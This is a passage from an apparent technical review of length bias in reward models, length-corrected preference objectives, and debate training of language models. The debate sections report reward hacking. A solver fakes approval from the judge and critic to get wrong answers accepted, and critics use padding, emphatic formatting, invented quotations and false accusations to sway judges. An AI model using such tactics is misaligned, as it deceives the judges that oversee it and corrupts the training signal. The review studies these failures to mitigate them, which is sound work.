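In the first two rows, ODIN's scores had almost no correlation with length, yet ODIN favoured the longer answer nearly three-quarters of the time on one dataset and about half the time on the other. The correlation that ODIN minimises is evidently a poor predictor of which of two answers will win. Both newer designs favour the longer answer about as often as the human raters did. This is encouraging but doesn't prove that the bias is gone, because the raters presumably liked some padding too.

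Zhao and colleagues tested FiMi-RM on best-of-8 selection and direct preference optimisation, but not on reinforcement learning. In best-of-8 selection, FiMi-RM raised the length-controlled win rate on AlpacaEval from 68.3% to 72.6% with Qwen and from 62.9% to 66.7% with Gemma. ODIN scored 71.4% with Qwen and 63.5% with Gemma.

### Pairs that vary one thing at a time

The designs so far all try to separate length from content in data where the two occur together. Kim, Oh and Lee (2025), in *Mitigating Length Bias in RLHF through a Causal Lens*, instead changed the data by having GPT-4o-mini rewrite answers to different lengths while keeping their meaning. Suppose people preferred answer A to a shorter answer B, and a reference reward model also scores A higher. If the model scores B higher once A is rewritten to B's length, length seems to have decided the original ranking. Kim and colleagues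 made several such rewrites of both answers in each pair, and counted the pair as length-biased if more than half of the rewrites reversed the model's ranking. By this measure, 23,651 of 49,861 pairs (47%) were length-biased.

They then built two kinds of training pair from the biased cases. One kind trains the new reward model to prefer B to the shortened A. The other pairs an answer with a rewrite of the same length but worse content, for example with details removed or facts changed. After removing duplicates, they had 412,286 pairs.

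The reference model, not people, labels the first kind of pair. If A had the better content and the reference model marked it down only because it was short, the new reward model is trained on a wrong label.

The results are hard to interpret. On votes from Chatbot Arena where people had preferred a much shorter answer, accuracy rose from 24.9% to 49.3%. On RewardBench, a standard test of picking the better of two answers, it rose from 48.6% to 50.6%. Guessing would score about 50% on both, so these reward models seem to have lost their bias towards length without becoming much better at recognising quality. Yet the policy trained with PPO on the new reward model had a length-controlled win rate of 37.2%, against 19.0% with the original, and its answers were little more than half as long. Perhaps the pairs with damaged content taught the reward model distinctions that matter during training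 but RewardBench doesn't test.

Kim and colleagues also rebuilt ODIN on the same small model, OpenLLaMA-3B. Its policy scored 12.2%, below the 17.0% the model scored before reinforcement learning. In Zhao and colleagues' tests, ODIN beat the ordinary reward model every time, by 0.4 to 3.1 points. All three teams that reran ODIN were comparing it with their own method and may have tuned ODIN less carefully, but its benefits seem to depend on the model and the data.

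### Correcting the scores of a finished model

Huang, Qiu and colleagues (2025), in *Post-hoc Reward Calibration*, leave the reward model as it is and correct its scores afterwards. They treat each score as the sum of an unbiased score and a bias $b(n)$ that depends only on length. To estimate $b$ at a given length, they fit a line to the scores of texts with similar lengths, giving the closest texts the most weight. They then repeat the fit with less weight on texts that lie far from the curve. The corrected difference between two texts is

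$$\big[r(y_1)-r(y_2)\big]-\big[\hat b(n_1)-\hat b(n_2)\big].$$

The method needs no new labels, and correcting 300,000 scores takes 30 seconds on one processor. But it relies on the strong assumption that texts of different lengths are equally good on average. For cases where this assumption fails, Huang and colleagues offer a constant that scales the correction up or down.

Across 33 reward models, the correction raised RewardBench scores by an average of 3.1 points, with changes for individual models ranging from −1.0 to +9.2. A fixed penalty per character raised scores by 2.2 points, so most of the benefit didn't require fitting a curve. The curve helped more in training. Huang and colleagues had reward models pick the best and worst of five answers to each prompt, then trained Llama-3-8B and Gemma-2-9B on these pairs with direct preference optimisation. Correcting the scores with the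 curve raised length-controlled win rates by 7 to 10 points over uncorrected scores, and by 1 to 4 points over the fixed penalty.

Lamparth and colleagues retested this correction on five reward models. It nearly removed the correlation between score and length over all answers, but not among answers to the same prompt. The table gives the same-prompt correlations for each model and the accuracy of the best of 64 answers on GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems.

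| Reward model | AlpacaEval, before → after | GSM8K, before → after | GSM8K accuracy, before → after |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeBERTa (older) | 0.168 → 0.048 | 0.297 → 0.015 | 32.8% → 32.3% |
| Allen Institute, Llama 8B | −0.061 → −0.099 | 0.030 → 0.146 | 71.5% → 67.9% |
| Skywork, Llama 8B | 0.134 → −0.065 | 0.022 → 0.112 | 68.3% → 68.3% |
| Skywork, Qwen 8B | 0.065 → −0.138 | −0.005 → 0.134 | 71.9% → 71.3% |
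| Skywork, Qwen 0.6B | 0.088 → −0.228 | −0.024 → 0.074 | 65.8% → 66.2% |

On AlpacaEval, four of the five models ended up favouring shorter answers to the same prompt. On GSM8K, all five ended up favouring longer ones, and one model's accuracy fell by 3.6 points.

Correcting for length can create a length bias in a reward model that had none. Suppose answers to essay prompts average 400 words and a score of 5, answers to factual prompts average 100 words and a score of 2, and length doesn't affect the scores of answers to the same prompt. The fitted curve rises by 0.01 points per word, so subtracting it takes 0.5 points from an answer that is 50 words longer than its rivals. The reverse may have happened on GSM8K. Hard problems tend to get long solutions that are often wrong, which would make the curve slope downwards, and subtracting it would reward length.

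The retest is partly compatible with the original results. Huang and colleagues found that reward models with a strong length bias benefit most, and they trained with two such models. In the retest, the correction worked as intended on DeBERTa, which had the strongest length bias when comparing answers to the same prompt. The newer models had little of this bias to remove. Lamparth and colleagues also used one correction strength throughout, so tuning it might have avoided some of the damage.

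### What a debate judge would need

A frozen judge has no separate heads for length and quality, so a trainer who wants ODIN's design has to train a judge. This requires access to the model's weights, because developers' fine-tuning services generally don't let customers add heads or change the loss.

The design would also have to change. ODIN scores one answer at a time, but a debate judge reads both sides and gives a single verdict, and whether a rebuttal is any good depends on what it rebuts. The natural version splits the judge's log-odds for Alice into $\ell^Q+\ell^L$ and replaces the length of a text with the difference $D=n_A-n_B$ between the two sides:

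$$\big|\rho(\ell^Q,D)\big|-\rho(\ell^L,D).$$

When both sides of a debate have the same role, the trainer can also show it to the judge twice, with the sides swapped the second time, and average the results so that neither side gains from its position.

The quality head would still contain everything except length, including harsh language like that of Wells and colleagues' critics. Lamparth and colleagues surveyed 30 published methods for correcting reward biases and found none that measured how confident the trained policy had become.

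A trained judge also needs labels, and labels from human verdicts reflect people's preference for longer speeches. Labels from questions with known answers avoid that problem, but honest speeches may be longer on average because refutations take space. Length would then predict who is right, and ordinary training would teach the judge to use it. It would stop being predictive once dishonest debaters learned to write just as much, so there is a case for removing length from the score even when it predicts the truth in the training data.

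Calibration is the easier option for a frozen judge. Huang and colleagues applied their method to GPT-4's pairwise verdicts in AlpacaEval, which raised the resulting chatbot ranking's rank correlation with Chatbot Arena's from 0.927 to 0.974. A debate trainer could fit the judge's log-odds against $D$ and subtract the fitted curve. Entering every debate twice, once from each side, makes the curve symmetric, so the corrected rewards still sum to one. The fit takes little enough compute to repeat as the debaters' writing changes.

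The assumption behind calibration is less likely to hold in debate than in chat, but a trainer can check it on questions with known answers. Among debates where one speech is about 100 words longer, the longer speech should come from the honest side half the time. If it came from the honest side 70% of the time, the curve would include some of the value of honest explanation, and subtracting the whole curve would favour the dishonest side.

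The useful length of a speech also depends on the accusation it answers. In the earlier example, a 20-word accusation took 120 words to refute. The adaptive weight of Bu and colleagues might account for this if it depended on the opponent's last speech as well as the question. However, each debater would then write part of the text that sets the other side's weight, a problem that doesn't arise for a chatbot, which cannot change its prompt. Suppose the length head assigns 0.004 log-odds per word, and Alice learns to phrase a serious accusation as a passing remark, which lowers the weight on Bob's reply from 0.8 to 0.2. His 120-word refutation then loses about 0.29 in log-odds because of her phrasing.

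The rewriting method of Kim and colleagues may transfer best. Like the earlier suggestion of inserting empty sentences, it can measure a frozen judge's bias without training anything. A model rewrites one speech to be 100 words shorter with the same content, and the judge reads both versions against the same opposing speech. If the log-odds that the speech wins fall from 0.9 to 0.5, each extra word had raised them by 0.004 without adding content. Averaging over many debates gives a rate that doesn't depend on honest and dishonest speeches being equally long. The rewriter would have to keep every quotation and every step of the argument, which gets harder as the speeches get better. In a debate with several turns, the opponent's replies may also quote or answer words that the rewrite has removed, so the method is restricted to closing speeches and to debates where both sides write at once.

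## Preference objectives with a length term

The New York University debaters were trained with a variant of direct preference optimisation (DPO). DPO learns from pairs of texts, a winner and a loser, without a reward model whose score a trainer could correct. A length correction must therefore go into either the loss or the labels that mark which text won.

### The DPO loss

DPO starts from the exact solution to KL-regularised training, in which the trained policy is the reference model reweighted by $\exp(r/\beta)$. Solving that formula for the reward gives

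$$r(x,y)=\beta\log\frac{\pi(y|x)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y|x)}+\beta\log Z(x).$$

Every policy thus implies a reward, which is high for texts that the policy makes more probable than the reference model does. The Bradley–Terry model needs only the difference in reward between two texts. If both texts answer the same prompt, $\beta\log Z(x)$ cancels, and for a winner $y_w$ and a loser $y_l$ the difference is

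$$u=\beta\log\frac{\pi(y_w|x)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y_w|x)}-\beta\log\frac{\pi(y_l|x)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y_l|x)}.$$

The loss is $-\log\sigma(u)$, averaged over the pairs. Each update raises the winner's probability and lowers the loser's, weighted by $\sigma(-u)$. This weight starts at 0.50, when the policy and the reference model are identical, and shrinks as the policy learns to rank the pair correctly.

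The DPO loss doesn't depend on why a text won, so, as *Selective Tie Learning* (2026) points out, DPO can lower it by using any feature that predicts the winner. Suppose the longer of two equally good texts has about a 65% chance of winning (log-odds of 0.6). The loss is then lowest at $u=0.6$. With $\beta=0.1$, the policy reaches this value by multiplying the odds of the long text over the short one by $\exp(6)\approx400$.

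### Adding length to the loss

Park, Ermon and colleagues (2024), in *Disentangling Length from Quality in Direct Preference Optimization*, put a length charge into the training objective before deriving the loss. With $|y|$ for the number of tokens, the objective is

$$\mathbb{E}\big[r(x,y)-\alpha|y|\big]-\beta\,\mathrm{KL}(\pi\,\|\,\pi_{\text{ref}}).$$

This is the old objective with $r-\alpha|y|$ in place of $r$, so the solution has the same form:

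$$\pi^*(y|x)=\frac{1}{Z(x)}\,\pi_{\text{ref}}(y|x)\,\exp\!\Big(\frac{r(x,y)-\alpha|y|}{\beta}\Big).$$

Solving for $r$ now leaves an extra $\alpha|y|$:

$$r(x,y)=\beta\log\frac{\pi^*(y|x)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y|x)}+\beta\log Z(x)+\alpha|y|.$$

Taking the difference between winner and loser gives the length-regularised loss, known as R-DPO:

$$-\log\sigma\Big(u+\alpha\big(|y_w|-|y_l|\big)\Big).$$

The penalty has a plus sign because $r$ is the reward behind the votes, including any preference the voters have for length. When a long text wins, the new term accounts for part of the win, so the policy has to account for only the rest.

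For texts of 300 and 150 tokens and $\alpha=0.01$, the length term is 1.5 or −1.5, depending on which text won. At the start of training, the weight on the update is $\sigma(-1.5)\approx0.18$ if the longer text won and $\sigma(1.5)\approx0.82$ if the shorter one did, compared with 0.50 without the term. Over many such pairs, the updates in the two directions cancel out when the longer text wins 82% of the time. If it wins less often, training favours the shorter text.

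Choosing $\alpha$ therefore means guessing the size of the bias. If the true bias is 0.004 per token, as in the 65% example, then $\alpha=0.004$ removes the push towards length. With $\alpha=0.01$, the loss is lowest at $u=0.6-1.5=-0.9$. If $\beta=0.1$, the probability of the long text relative to the short one is then about 8,000 times lower than in the reference model.

Lamparth and colleagues note that, at its optimum, R-DPO produces the same policy as reinforcement learning with a fixed penalty on length. But training on a fixed set of preference pairs may not reach that optimum, so they would judge the method by the trained policy's outputs.

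### The 2024 results

Park and colleagues trained Pythia 2.8B, a small open model, on two sets of human comparisons, one of Anthropic's helpful and harmless dialogues and one of Reddit post summaries. The preferred texts were only slightly longer on average than the rejected ones, at 79.6 tokens against 75.7 for dialogue and 37.9 against 35.2 for summaries. Plain DPO still produced answers about twice as long as those in the data. Adding the length term kept answers much closer to their length before DPO.

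GPT-4 then compared 256 answers from each model with the preferred answers in the data. At the same $\beta$, the length term raised win rates slightly on dialogue and lowered them slightly on summaries, but neither change was statistically significant. Plain DPO can also keep answers short with a high $\beta$, which holds the policy close to the reference model. At the same answer length, length-regularised runs with a low $\beta$ had win rates close to 20% higher than plain DPO on dialogue and 15% higher on summaries.

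In one dialogue comparison, plain DPO nearly doubled the length of the answers within the first tenth of a pass through the data, and its win rate peaked there. The length-regularised run kept improving for two passes and finished with a higher win rate and answers almost half as long.

Park and colleagues also measured how strongly each policy's implied reward depended on length. On the human comparisons, the correlation was weak or absent, and under a strong length term it was negative. On the policies' own texts, length explained 30% to 46% of the variance, even with the length term. This looks like the gap between audit data and a policy's own writing, but part of it may come from how the implied reward is calculated. The reward sums $\log(\pi/\pi_{\text{ref}})$ over the tokens of a text, and on a policy's own texts those terms are positive on average, so longer texts would score higher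 even if the policy had no bias towards length.

### Tests from 2025 and 2026

Retests support the length term as a way to shorten answers, but less so as a way to remove a bias. The most direct retest is *BA-DPO* (Ferrara, Rumi and Bonchi, 2026), which used MultiPref, a collection of 30,847 human judgments on 10,461 pairs of answers. It trained Qwen2.5-0.5B and Llama-3.1-8B with three random seeds per method.

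They also measured a "held-out gap", which is how much better a policy predicts voters' choices when one answer is at least 1.5 times as long as the other than when the lengths are similar. A policy that has learned the voters' length bias has a positive gap.

| Method | Qwen 0.5B: mean tokens | Gap | Llama 8B: mean tokens | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reference model | 289 | – | 310 | – |
| Plain DPO | 385 | 0.126 | 378 | 0.095 |
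| R-DPO, $\alpha=0.005$ | 311 | −0.040 | 317 | −0.038 |
| SamPO | 421 | 0.088 | 383 | 0.061 |
| BA-DPO (one learned bias) | 341 | 0.019 | 344 | 0.034 |

R-DPO removed 77% of the lengthening in the smaller model and 89% in the larger. Its gap turned negative, which Ferrara and colleagues interpret as a new preference for the shorter answer. Both policies still wrote slightly more than their reference models, so a policy can prefer the shorter answer in a fixed pair and still not write short answers itself.

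At $\alpha=0.02$, answers shrank to 138 tokens. For answers of 300 and 450 tokens, that setting attributes log-odds of 3.0 to the difference in length, but the longer answers in MultiPref had won by log-odds of 0.99. The share of answers with markdown, adjusted for length, rose from less than 0.60 in the reference models to 0.70. Ferrara and colleagues conclude that the pressure on length had moved to markdown, as Lamparth and colleagues' theory of bias substitution would suggest.

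BA-DPO learns the size of the length bias during training. In its simplest form, the loss is $-\log\sigma(u+\theta d)$, where $d$ is 1 if the winner was the much longer answer, −1 if the loser was, and 0 otherwise. The learned $\theta$ was between 0.69 and 0.81, and the method removed about half of the lengthening.

Learning $\theta$ doesn't determine how much of the preference for length is worth keeping. Ferrara and colleagues prove that adding a constant to the reward of every long answer and subtracting it from $\theta$ leaves every predicted vote unchanged, so no one can tell from the votes alone whether the preference is a shared bias or reflects real value in longer answers. In their runs, $\theta$ accounted for most of the preference because training started from the reference model and $\theta$ adapted faster than the policy. For a debate judge, the rewriting test described earlier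 could supply the missing information, since it measures the effect of extra words that add no content.

Other objectives divide by length instead of subtracting it. Because $u$ sums over tokens, the same change per token counts for more in a longer text. The technical report *Limite 1B* (2026) replaces the sum with an average, so that the implied reward becomes

$$\frac{\beta}{|y|}\log\frac{\pi(y|x)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y|x)},$$

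with $\beta=5$. *When Data is the Algorithm* (2025) used this loss by default for eight models. SimPO, whose loss *SteadyThought* (2026) sets out, also drops the reference model and requires the winner to lead by a fixed margin.

Averaging over tokens does not correct for a judge's preferences. At the start of training, the weight on each comparison is still 0.50 whichever text won. Each token in a 300-token text is adjusted half as strongly as each token in a 150-token text, but a padded winner still becomes more probable.

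The evidence for averaging is mixed. *Intrinsic Mutual Information as a Modulator for Preference Optimization* (2026) credits averaging with SimPO's better length-controlled win rates, but mainly treats it as a way to stabilise training. *Token-weighted Direct Preference Optimization with Attention* (2026) found that adding it to a token-weighted loss significantly lowered scores on two chat benchmarks. Averaging also weakens the effective $\beta$, which may explain some of that drop. *Normalized Rewards for Preference Optimization* (2026) compares versions with and without averaging on a form of AlpacaEval that doesn't correct for length. Averaging alone scored 0.4 to 1.6 points below plain DPO on three models. With an extra regularising term, the averaged version was 1.6 points ahead on one model and 0.4 behind on the other two.

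SamPO addresses the same arithmetic by comparing equal numbers of tokens from the two texts. In the MultiPref retest, its answers were longer than plain DPO's, clearly so in the smaller model. Equalising token counts is evidently not enough to control length when the labels favour longer answers.

### Two speeches for the same side

None of these tests involved debate. DPO's derivation doesn't allow a debate's winning and losing speeches to be used as a preference pair. The two debaters have different prompts, because each must defend a different answer, so the $Z(x)$ terms don't cancel. One debater is also defending the correct answer. If honest speeches are longer because they need room for refutations, a loss that compares opposing speeches would mix the value of honesty with the judge's preference for length.

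The pairs that Arnesen and colleagues used avoid both problems, because the same debater wrote both speeches at the same point in the debate. In either turn, the opponent's simultaneous speech is the same for both speeches in a pair. Some noise remains in the first turn, because a speech's score also depends on how the opponent happened to answer it in the second turn.

Training on such pairs with R-DPO's length term would penalize a debater only for the length of its own text. As under the own-length rule described earlier, the debater would still have a reason to avoid claims that invite a long reply.

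The $\alpha$ needed to cancel padding depends on how the trainer labels the pairs. In Arnesen and colleagues' runs, the log-odds of the target preference were seven times the difference in the judge's confidence. If the judge's bias toward length is 0.004 log-odds per word, each extra word raises the target's log-odds by about 0.007 in an even debate but by only 0.0025 when the judge is already 90% confident. An $\alpha$ that cancels padding in even debates is therefore nearly three times as large as it should be at 90% confidence.

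Fixed pairs also preserve verdicts against earlier versions of the opponent. Arnesen and colleagues trained the final model on equal numbers of pairs from two iterations, so half of the pairs recorded results against the debater before any DPO training. Suppose that debater ignored padding, but a later one points out that half the speech repeats itself. The old pairs would still train the policy to pad. A trainer could have the current opponent reply to the old openings and judge those debates again. Old second-turn speeches are harder to update because they respond to openings that the current opponent may no longer give.

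### Reweighting or relabelling

A trainer can correct the verdicts before deciding which speech won, instead of changing the loss. *RLearner-LLM* (2026) does something similar outside debate by including a length penalty in one version of the score it uses to rank candidate texts.

Suppose the judge's confidence in one side is 0.60 with a 300-word speech and 0.50 with a 150-word speech for the same side. If each word adds 0.004 to the log-odds, the 150 extra words account for 0.6. Subtracting this lowers the long speech's log-odds from 0.41 to −0.19, an adjusted verdict of 0.45, so the short speech now wins. The table shows the first update under each approach, with $\alpha$ measured per word. For probability labels, the weight is the distance between the target and the policy's current prediction.

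| Label | Correction | Speech favoured | Weight |
|---|---|---|---|
| Win or loss | None | Long | 0.50 |
| Win or loss | Length term, $\alpha=0.01$ | Long | 0.18 |
| Win or loss | Relabelling | Short | 0.50 |
| Probability | None | Long | 0.17 |
| Probability | Length term, $\alpha=0.007$ | Short | 0.07 |
| Probability | Target from adjusted verdicts | Short | 0.08 |

With win-or-loss labels, the length term changes how much weight a pair gets but never which speech the pair favours, however large $\alpha$ is. It can reverse the overall trend towards longer speeches only if the data contain enough pairs that the shorter speech won. With a consistent model judge, padding may decide nearly every close comparison. There are then few short winners to give more weight to, and the length term only slows the trend.

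Relabelling can reverse such pairs, but it relies heavily on the estimated bias. If the true rate were 0.002 per word, the long speech's adjusted verdict would be 0.53 and the original label would have been right. The reversed label would still count in full, as if the short speech had won easily. Probability labels reduce the effect of such errors, because a narrow adjusted win produces a small update. They also remove most of the difference between the two methods, as the last two rows show.

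*Style-Debiased DPO* (Yamamoto and Kawahara, 2026) makes a related case for reversing labels. To train a model to recall facts from documents it had already trained on, Yamamoto and Kawahara paired reference answers with the model's own. About two thirds of the model's answers were factually correct and differed from the reference only in style, but plain DPO still treated them as rejected answers. Dropping or down-weighting those pairs would leave the style signal in the remaining pairs, so the paper reverses their labels instead. With two factual pairs for every three style-only pairs, each reversed pair gets a weight of 2/3, which cancels the style signal: $2-3\times\tfrac{2}{3}=0$.

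Plain DPO did not improve accuracy on questions about the QuALITY stories, but the reversed version did. The cancellation assumes that winners differ in style from losers in the same way throughout the data. This is plausible when one group consists of reference answers and the other of a model's own, but not when the same debater wrote both speeches. Reversal also taught the model not to stop, so it repeated itself endlessly until Yamamoto and Kawahara excluded the end-of-text token from the loss.

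## Debate and persuasion training with length limits in the reward

Two published projects have trained models to argue with a length limit in the reward. Kenton and colleagues limited the critic's words in their mathematics debates, and a group at the University of Illinois limited the length of arguments from models trained to persuade another model. Both teams chose their limits by hand and did not measure how much length sways the reader. These are still the closest published runs to training debaters on verdicts corrected for length and style.

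### A word limit for the critic

In the DeepMind runs, a model in the class of Gemini 2.5 Flash played both Alice and Bob, and the smaller Gemini 2.5 Flash Lite was the judge. The problems resembled those of the AIME contest. The judge model solved 66.7% of the held-out problems on its own. Alice started slightly below that level but soon passed it, so she was better than the judge at solving the problems for most of the training.

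Alice's solutions had no word limit. Bob's critiques had a limit of 50, 100 or 150 words, depending on the run. His prompt stated the limit, and his reward fell in proportion to any excess. If $r$ is the share of the judge's votes for Alice, $n$ the length of the critique and $N$ the limit, Bob's reward was

$$(1-r)-c\,\max(0,\,n-N).$$

The paper doesn't give the penalty per word, $c$. In the earlier examples, each extra word adds 0.004 to the judge's log-odds, which raises the reward by about 0.001 in an even debate. At that rate, $c$ would have to be larger than about 0.001 to stop padding.

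A length limit caps the advantage a debater can gain from the judge's length bias but doesn't remove it, because the reward doesn't penalize words below the limit. A critic with a good 40-word objection can still pad it to 150 words. At the same illustrative rate, just 50 words of padding would raise the critic's chance of winning an otherwise even debate from 50% to 55%.

### Accuracy with and without a critic

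Kenton and colleagues compared debate with two kinds of training that had no critic. In one, the baseline, the judge read only Alice's solution. In the other, a program rewarded Alice for matching the true answer, which gives a rough upper limit on what a judge's rewards could achieve. The table shows the best accuracy on held-out problems during training.

| Source of Alice's reward | Runs | Peak accuracy | Lower end of 95% interval |
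|---|---|---|---|
| Judge alone | 3 | 72.6% | 71.7% |
| Judge after reading a critique | 4 | 74.7% | 73.7% |
| True answers | 1 | 77.3% | 75.9% |

Adding the critic closed about 45% of the gap between the judge alone and the true answers. The calculated probability that debate had the higher peak was 99.9%, but Kenton and colleagues warn that this figure overstates the certainty because the calculation treats several attempts at the same problem as independent.

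They put more weight on what happened after Alice's accuracy peaked. In the baseline, her reward kept rising while her accuracy fell. With a critic, her accuracy levelled off. This matters because a developer without correct answers can't tell when accuracy has peaked, and so can't tell when to stop training.

To track the judge, the team used the Matthews correlation coefficient (MCC). If the judge accepts $a$ correct and $b$ wrong solutions, and rejects $u$ correct and $v$ wrong ones, the coefficient is

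$$\frac{av-bu}{\sqrt{(a+b)(u+v)(a+u)(b+v)}}.$$

It is 1 for a perfect judge and about 0 for one that guesses.

Suppose 75 of 100 solutions are correct. A judge that accepts 70 of these and 5 of the 25 wrong ones has a Matthews correlation coefficient (MCC) of 0.73. If Alice learns to make her wrong answers more convincing, the judge might accept 74 correct solutions and 20 wrong ones. Her average reward would rise from 0.75 to 0.94, while the MCC would fall to 0.34. Kenton and colleagues define reward hacking as a fall in the MCC during training. The MCC fell steadily in the baseline and stayed stable for much longer in debate.

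Part of that stability may come from slower learning, since a slower model should also take longer to find the judge's weaknesses. The team cut the learning rate to a quarter for debate, and only about half of each batch trained Alice's solutions. If the runs had equal numbers of steps, the end of a debate run would correspond, very roughly, to the first quarter of a baseline run.

But slower learning doesn't explain the higher peak, and the solutions also differed. By 30% of the way through training, about 90% of the baseline's solutions contained comments in which Alice impersonated the judge or Bob. In one published example, she gave a wrong answer to a counting problem, surrounded it with made-up approval from both of them, and added "Easy win," and the judge accepted it. Alice did not develop this habit when a real Bob followed her.

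Limiting length without adding an opponent did not work as well. In a separate single-player run, Alice had to write her solution in numbered steps, each with a maximum number of characters, and lost reward for breaking the format. Her accuracy peaked below the baseline's and eventually fell faster. Kenton and colleagues suspect that the format left less capacity for the mathematics. The limit applied to each step rather than to the whole solution, so a simpler length penalty might still work, but the run shows that keeping the parts of an argument short doesn't necessarily protect the judge.

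The critic also seems to have needed training. In preliminary runs with a fixed critic, debate did no better than the baseline. Kenton and colleagues contrast their results with those of Gould and colleagues, who used best-of-N selection. Gould and colleagues found that adding a critic raised accuracy but optimising it added little. If a fixed critic were good enough, a trainer could avoid changes in the critic's style.

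### How the critiques changed

In the preliminary runs without a word limit, Bob's longer critiques won on almost every problem. Kenton and colleagues add that Alice's accuracy collapsed. They now think a critic will learn to hack the judge unless something restrains it.

With a length limit, Bob learned mainly to point out steps that Alice had skipped or failed to justify, and to quibble over the wording of the problem, for example whether its numbers had to be real. Quibbles sometimes won him a few of the judge's eight votes but rarely a majority.

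| Judge | Word limit | What changed in the arguments | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Standard | None (preliminary runs) | Much longer critiques | Bob wins almost every problem and accuracy collapses |
| Standard | 150 | More aggressive critiques, with bold text and emphatic language | Bob occasionally dominates, but accuracy is stable |
| Weakened | Yes | Invented quotations, false claims that Alice misread the problem, bold text and capitals | Bob easily sways the judge |
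| Weakened, with a rebuttal by Alice | Yes | The same from Bob; bold text, capitals and accusations from Alice | The judge is more reliable than without the rebuttal |

The weakened judge was the same model without private reasoning and with fewer than 50 words for its visible response, so it was unlikely to solve a problem by itself. With this judge, letting Alice reply to Bob's critique brought her accuracy close to its level under the standard judge, even though her replies were often as overwrought as his critiques. Preliminary runs with the standard judge showed no benefit from the extra turn.

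Prompts did little to prevent any of this. The judge was told to ignore persuasive language and warned that Bob would look for flaws even in correct solutions. In most runs, Bob was told to confirm a correct solution, which he did often early in training but rarely by the end. He ended up with the same habits when he was told to give the strongest evidence against Alice.

Two published debates show that a correct critique and a false one can be similar in style. In the first, Alice minimised an expression by using a boundary value that no allowed numbers can reach. Bob explained this in about 70 words, and the judge checked his claim and ruled against Alice. In the second, Alice solved a logarithm problem correctly. Bob wrote about 80 words accusing her of contradicting herself, and the judge worked through the algebra and rejected the accusation. Both times, Bob said he had found a "single,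 outcome-changing error", a phrase from his prompt. A regression on length and tone would have adjusted the two verdicts by almost the same amount.

Invented quotations are easier to deal with because Alice's solution is part of the transcript, so a program could check Bob's quotations against it. Anthropic used a similar program in 2023 to check quotations against a hidden passage.

### Whether the limit caused the emphasis

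Bob's capitals and bold text might be bias substitution, meaning that he turned to emphasis because he couldn't pad his critiques. Testing this by the definition of Lamparth and colleagues would require measuring emphasis in two critics trained in the same way except for the length penalty. The published runs don't provide this comparison. Kenton and colleagues describe the critiques from the runs without a limit as verbose but don't report how emphatic they were. Their account of style comes from a partly automated reading of transcripts, without counts of bold or emphatic words.

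In the reported comparison, Bob became more aggressive with a 150-word limit than with a 50-word limit, the opposite of what we would expect if tight limits pushed critics from padding to emphasis. This may be because a critic with 50 words needs most of them to state an objection, while one with 150 also has room to call it catastrophic. With about one run per limit, the difference could also be due to chance.

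A word limit could still plausibly encourage emphasis. Bold text and capitals add no words, so the limit doesn't restrict them. Emphasis, like padding, also raises Bob's reward more when the debate is close, because his reward is a probability. Suppose emphatic formatting adds 0.5 to the judge's log-odds in Bob's favour. If he already has a 95% chance of winning through sheer length, the formatting raises his reward by only about 0.02. If a word limit has brought the debate back to even, the same formatting raises it by about 0.12.

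This would make emphasis more rewarding under a length limit even if the judge stayed the same. But the calculation assumes that the unlimited critic has already learned to win by length. Earlier in training, when its debates are still close, emphasis would increase its reward just as much, and the critic might learn both habits.

The runs with the weakened judge suggest that emphasis depends on how carefully the judge reads. When the judge could no longer check the mathematics, Bob came to rely mainly on invented quotations and false claims. These runs also had a word limit, so we can't tell from them what he would have written without one. The effect of the length penalty is also hard to isolate, because Bob's prompt told him not to exceed the limit and he might have obeyed without a penalty.

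In the Llama experiment by Lamparth and colleagues, a length penalty was followed by higher stated confidence. The experiment also included matching runs without the penalty, so it is better evidence of bias substitution, even though it involved no debate.

### What a short critique leaves out

Kenton and colleagues note that a critic held to their 150-word limit may be unable to explain a subtle error clearly enough for a weaker judge to follow, even when a longer explanation would help. They add that the judge may then accept solutions with subtle flaws, and training would reward Alice for them.

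The number of words a debater needs depends on the kind of error. In the example with the unreachable boundary value, one wrong step invalidated the solution, and 70 words were enough to identify it. An error that appears only when several distant steps are compared, or one that the judge lacks the background to recognise, could take much longer to explain. The instruction in Bob's prompt to stop after one decisive point suits simpler errors.

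The limit might also explain why debate stopped 2.6 points short of training on true answers. Kenton and colleagues don't know why it did, but runs with different limits reached similar peaks, which is some evidence against this explanation. If too few words had limited accuracy, the critic with 150 words should have helped Alice more than the one with 50. However, the 150-word critic was also more aggressive, and its worse behaviour may have offset the benefit of better explanations. Some errors may also take more than 150 words to explain.

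Another experiment suggests that limited space is not the only obstacle. The team froze Alice and used the true answers to train Bob in two ways. When Bob was rewarded for correctly classifying her solutions as right or wrong, he learned to do this reasonably well. When he was rewarded for convincing the frozen judge of the truth, he improved only slowly. Kenton and colleagues suggest that the judge's decisions were too noisy to learn from or too hard to change. Allowing longer critiques would not solve either problem.

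Like Wells and colleagues, Kenton and colleagues think that some bad behaviour by the critic, Bob, may be acceptable, because they discard everything but Alice's first answer once training ends. They compare Bob to a defence attorney who argues as strongly as possible whatever the facts. They concede that he fell short of even this ideal, because many of his tactics were superficial attempts to sway the judge. They also point out that Bob has the advantage of moving second, since he can adapt his critique to Alice's solution, while she must write one that withstands any critique he might make.

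### Why two teams reached different conclusions

Wells and colleagues found that debate training improved solutions but made the judge less reliable, whereas in the DeepMind runs the judge stayed reliable for longer. Kenton and colleagues attribute the difference mainly to saturation, meaning that Wells and colleagues' starting model had little left to learn because it already solved most of the problems and judged solutions well. They think this led Wells and colleagues to handicap the model with a 768-token limit on reasoning. Kenton and colleagues also used more capable models and updated all of the model's weights.

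Saturation could well encourage baseless attacks. If 95% of solutions are correct, a critic can win at most 5% of debates without fooling the judge, so almost all the reward available to it comes from fooling the judge. In the DeepMind runs, about a third of Alice's solutions were wrong at the start and a quarter at the peak, so Bob had much more to gain from finding real errors.

But saturation can't be the whole explanation, because DeepMind's critics also learned to exploit the judge when they had no word limit, even though Kenton and colleagues had chosen problems with plenty of room for improvement. The critics of Wells and colleagues had a 768-token limit, which still gave them over three times the space of DeepMind's 150-word critic. The two studies agree on this point more than their conclusions suggest, since critics with a lot of space learned to exploit the judge in both.

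The judges also differed in strength. Kenton and colleagues found that when they weakened their judge, it became much less reliable under debate training, even with a word limit. The weakened judge faced critics similar to those of Wells and colleagues, whose weaker judge was Llama 3.1 8B.

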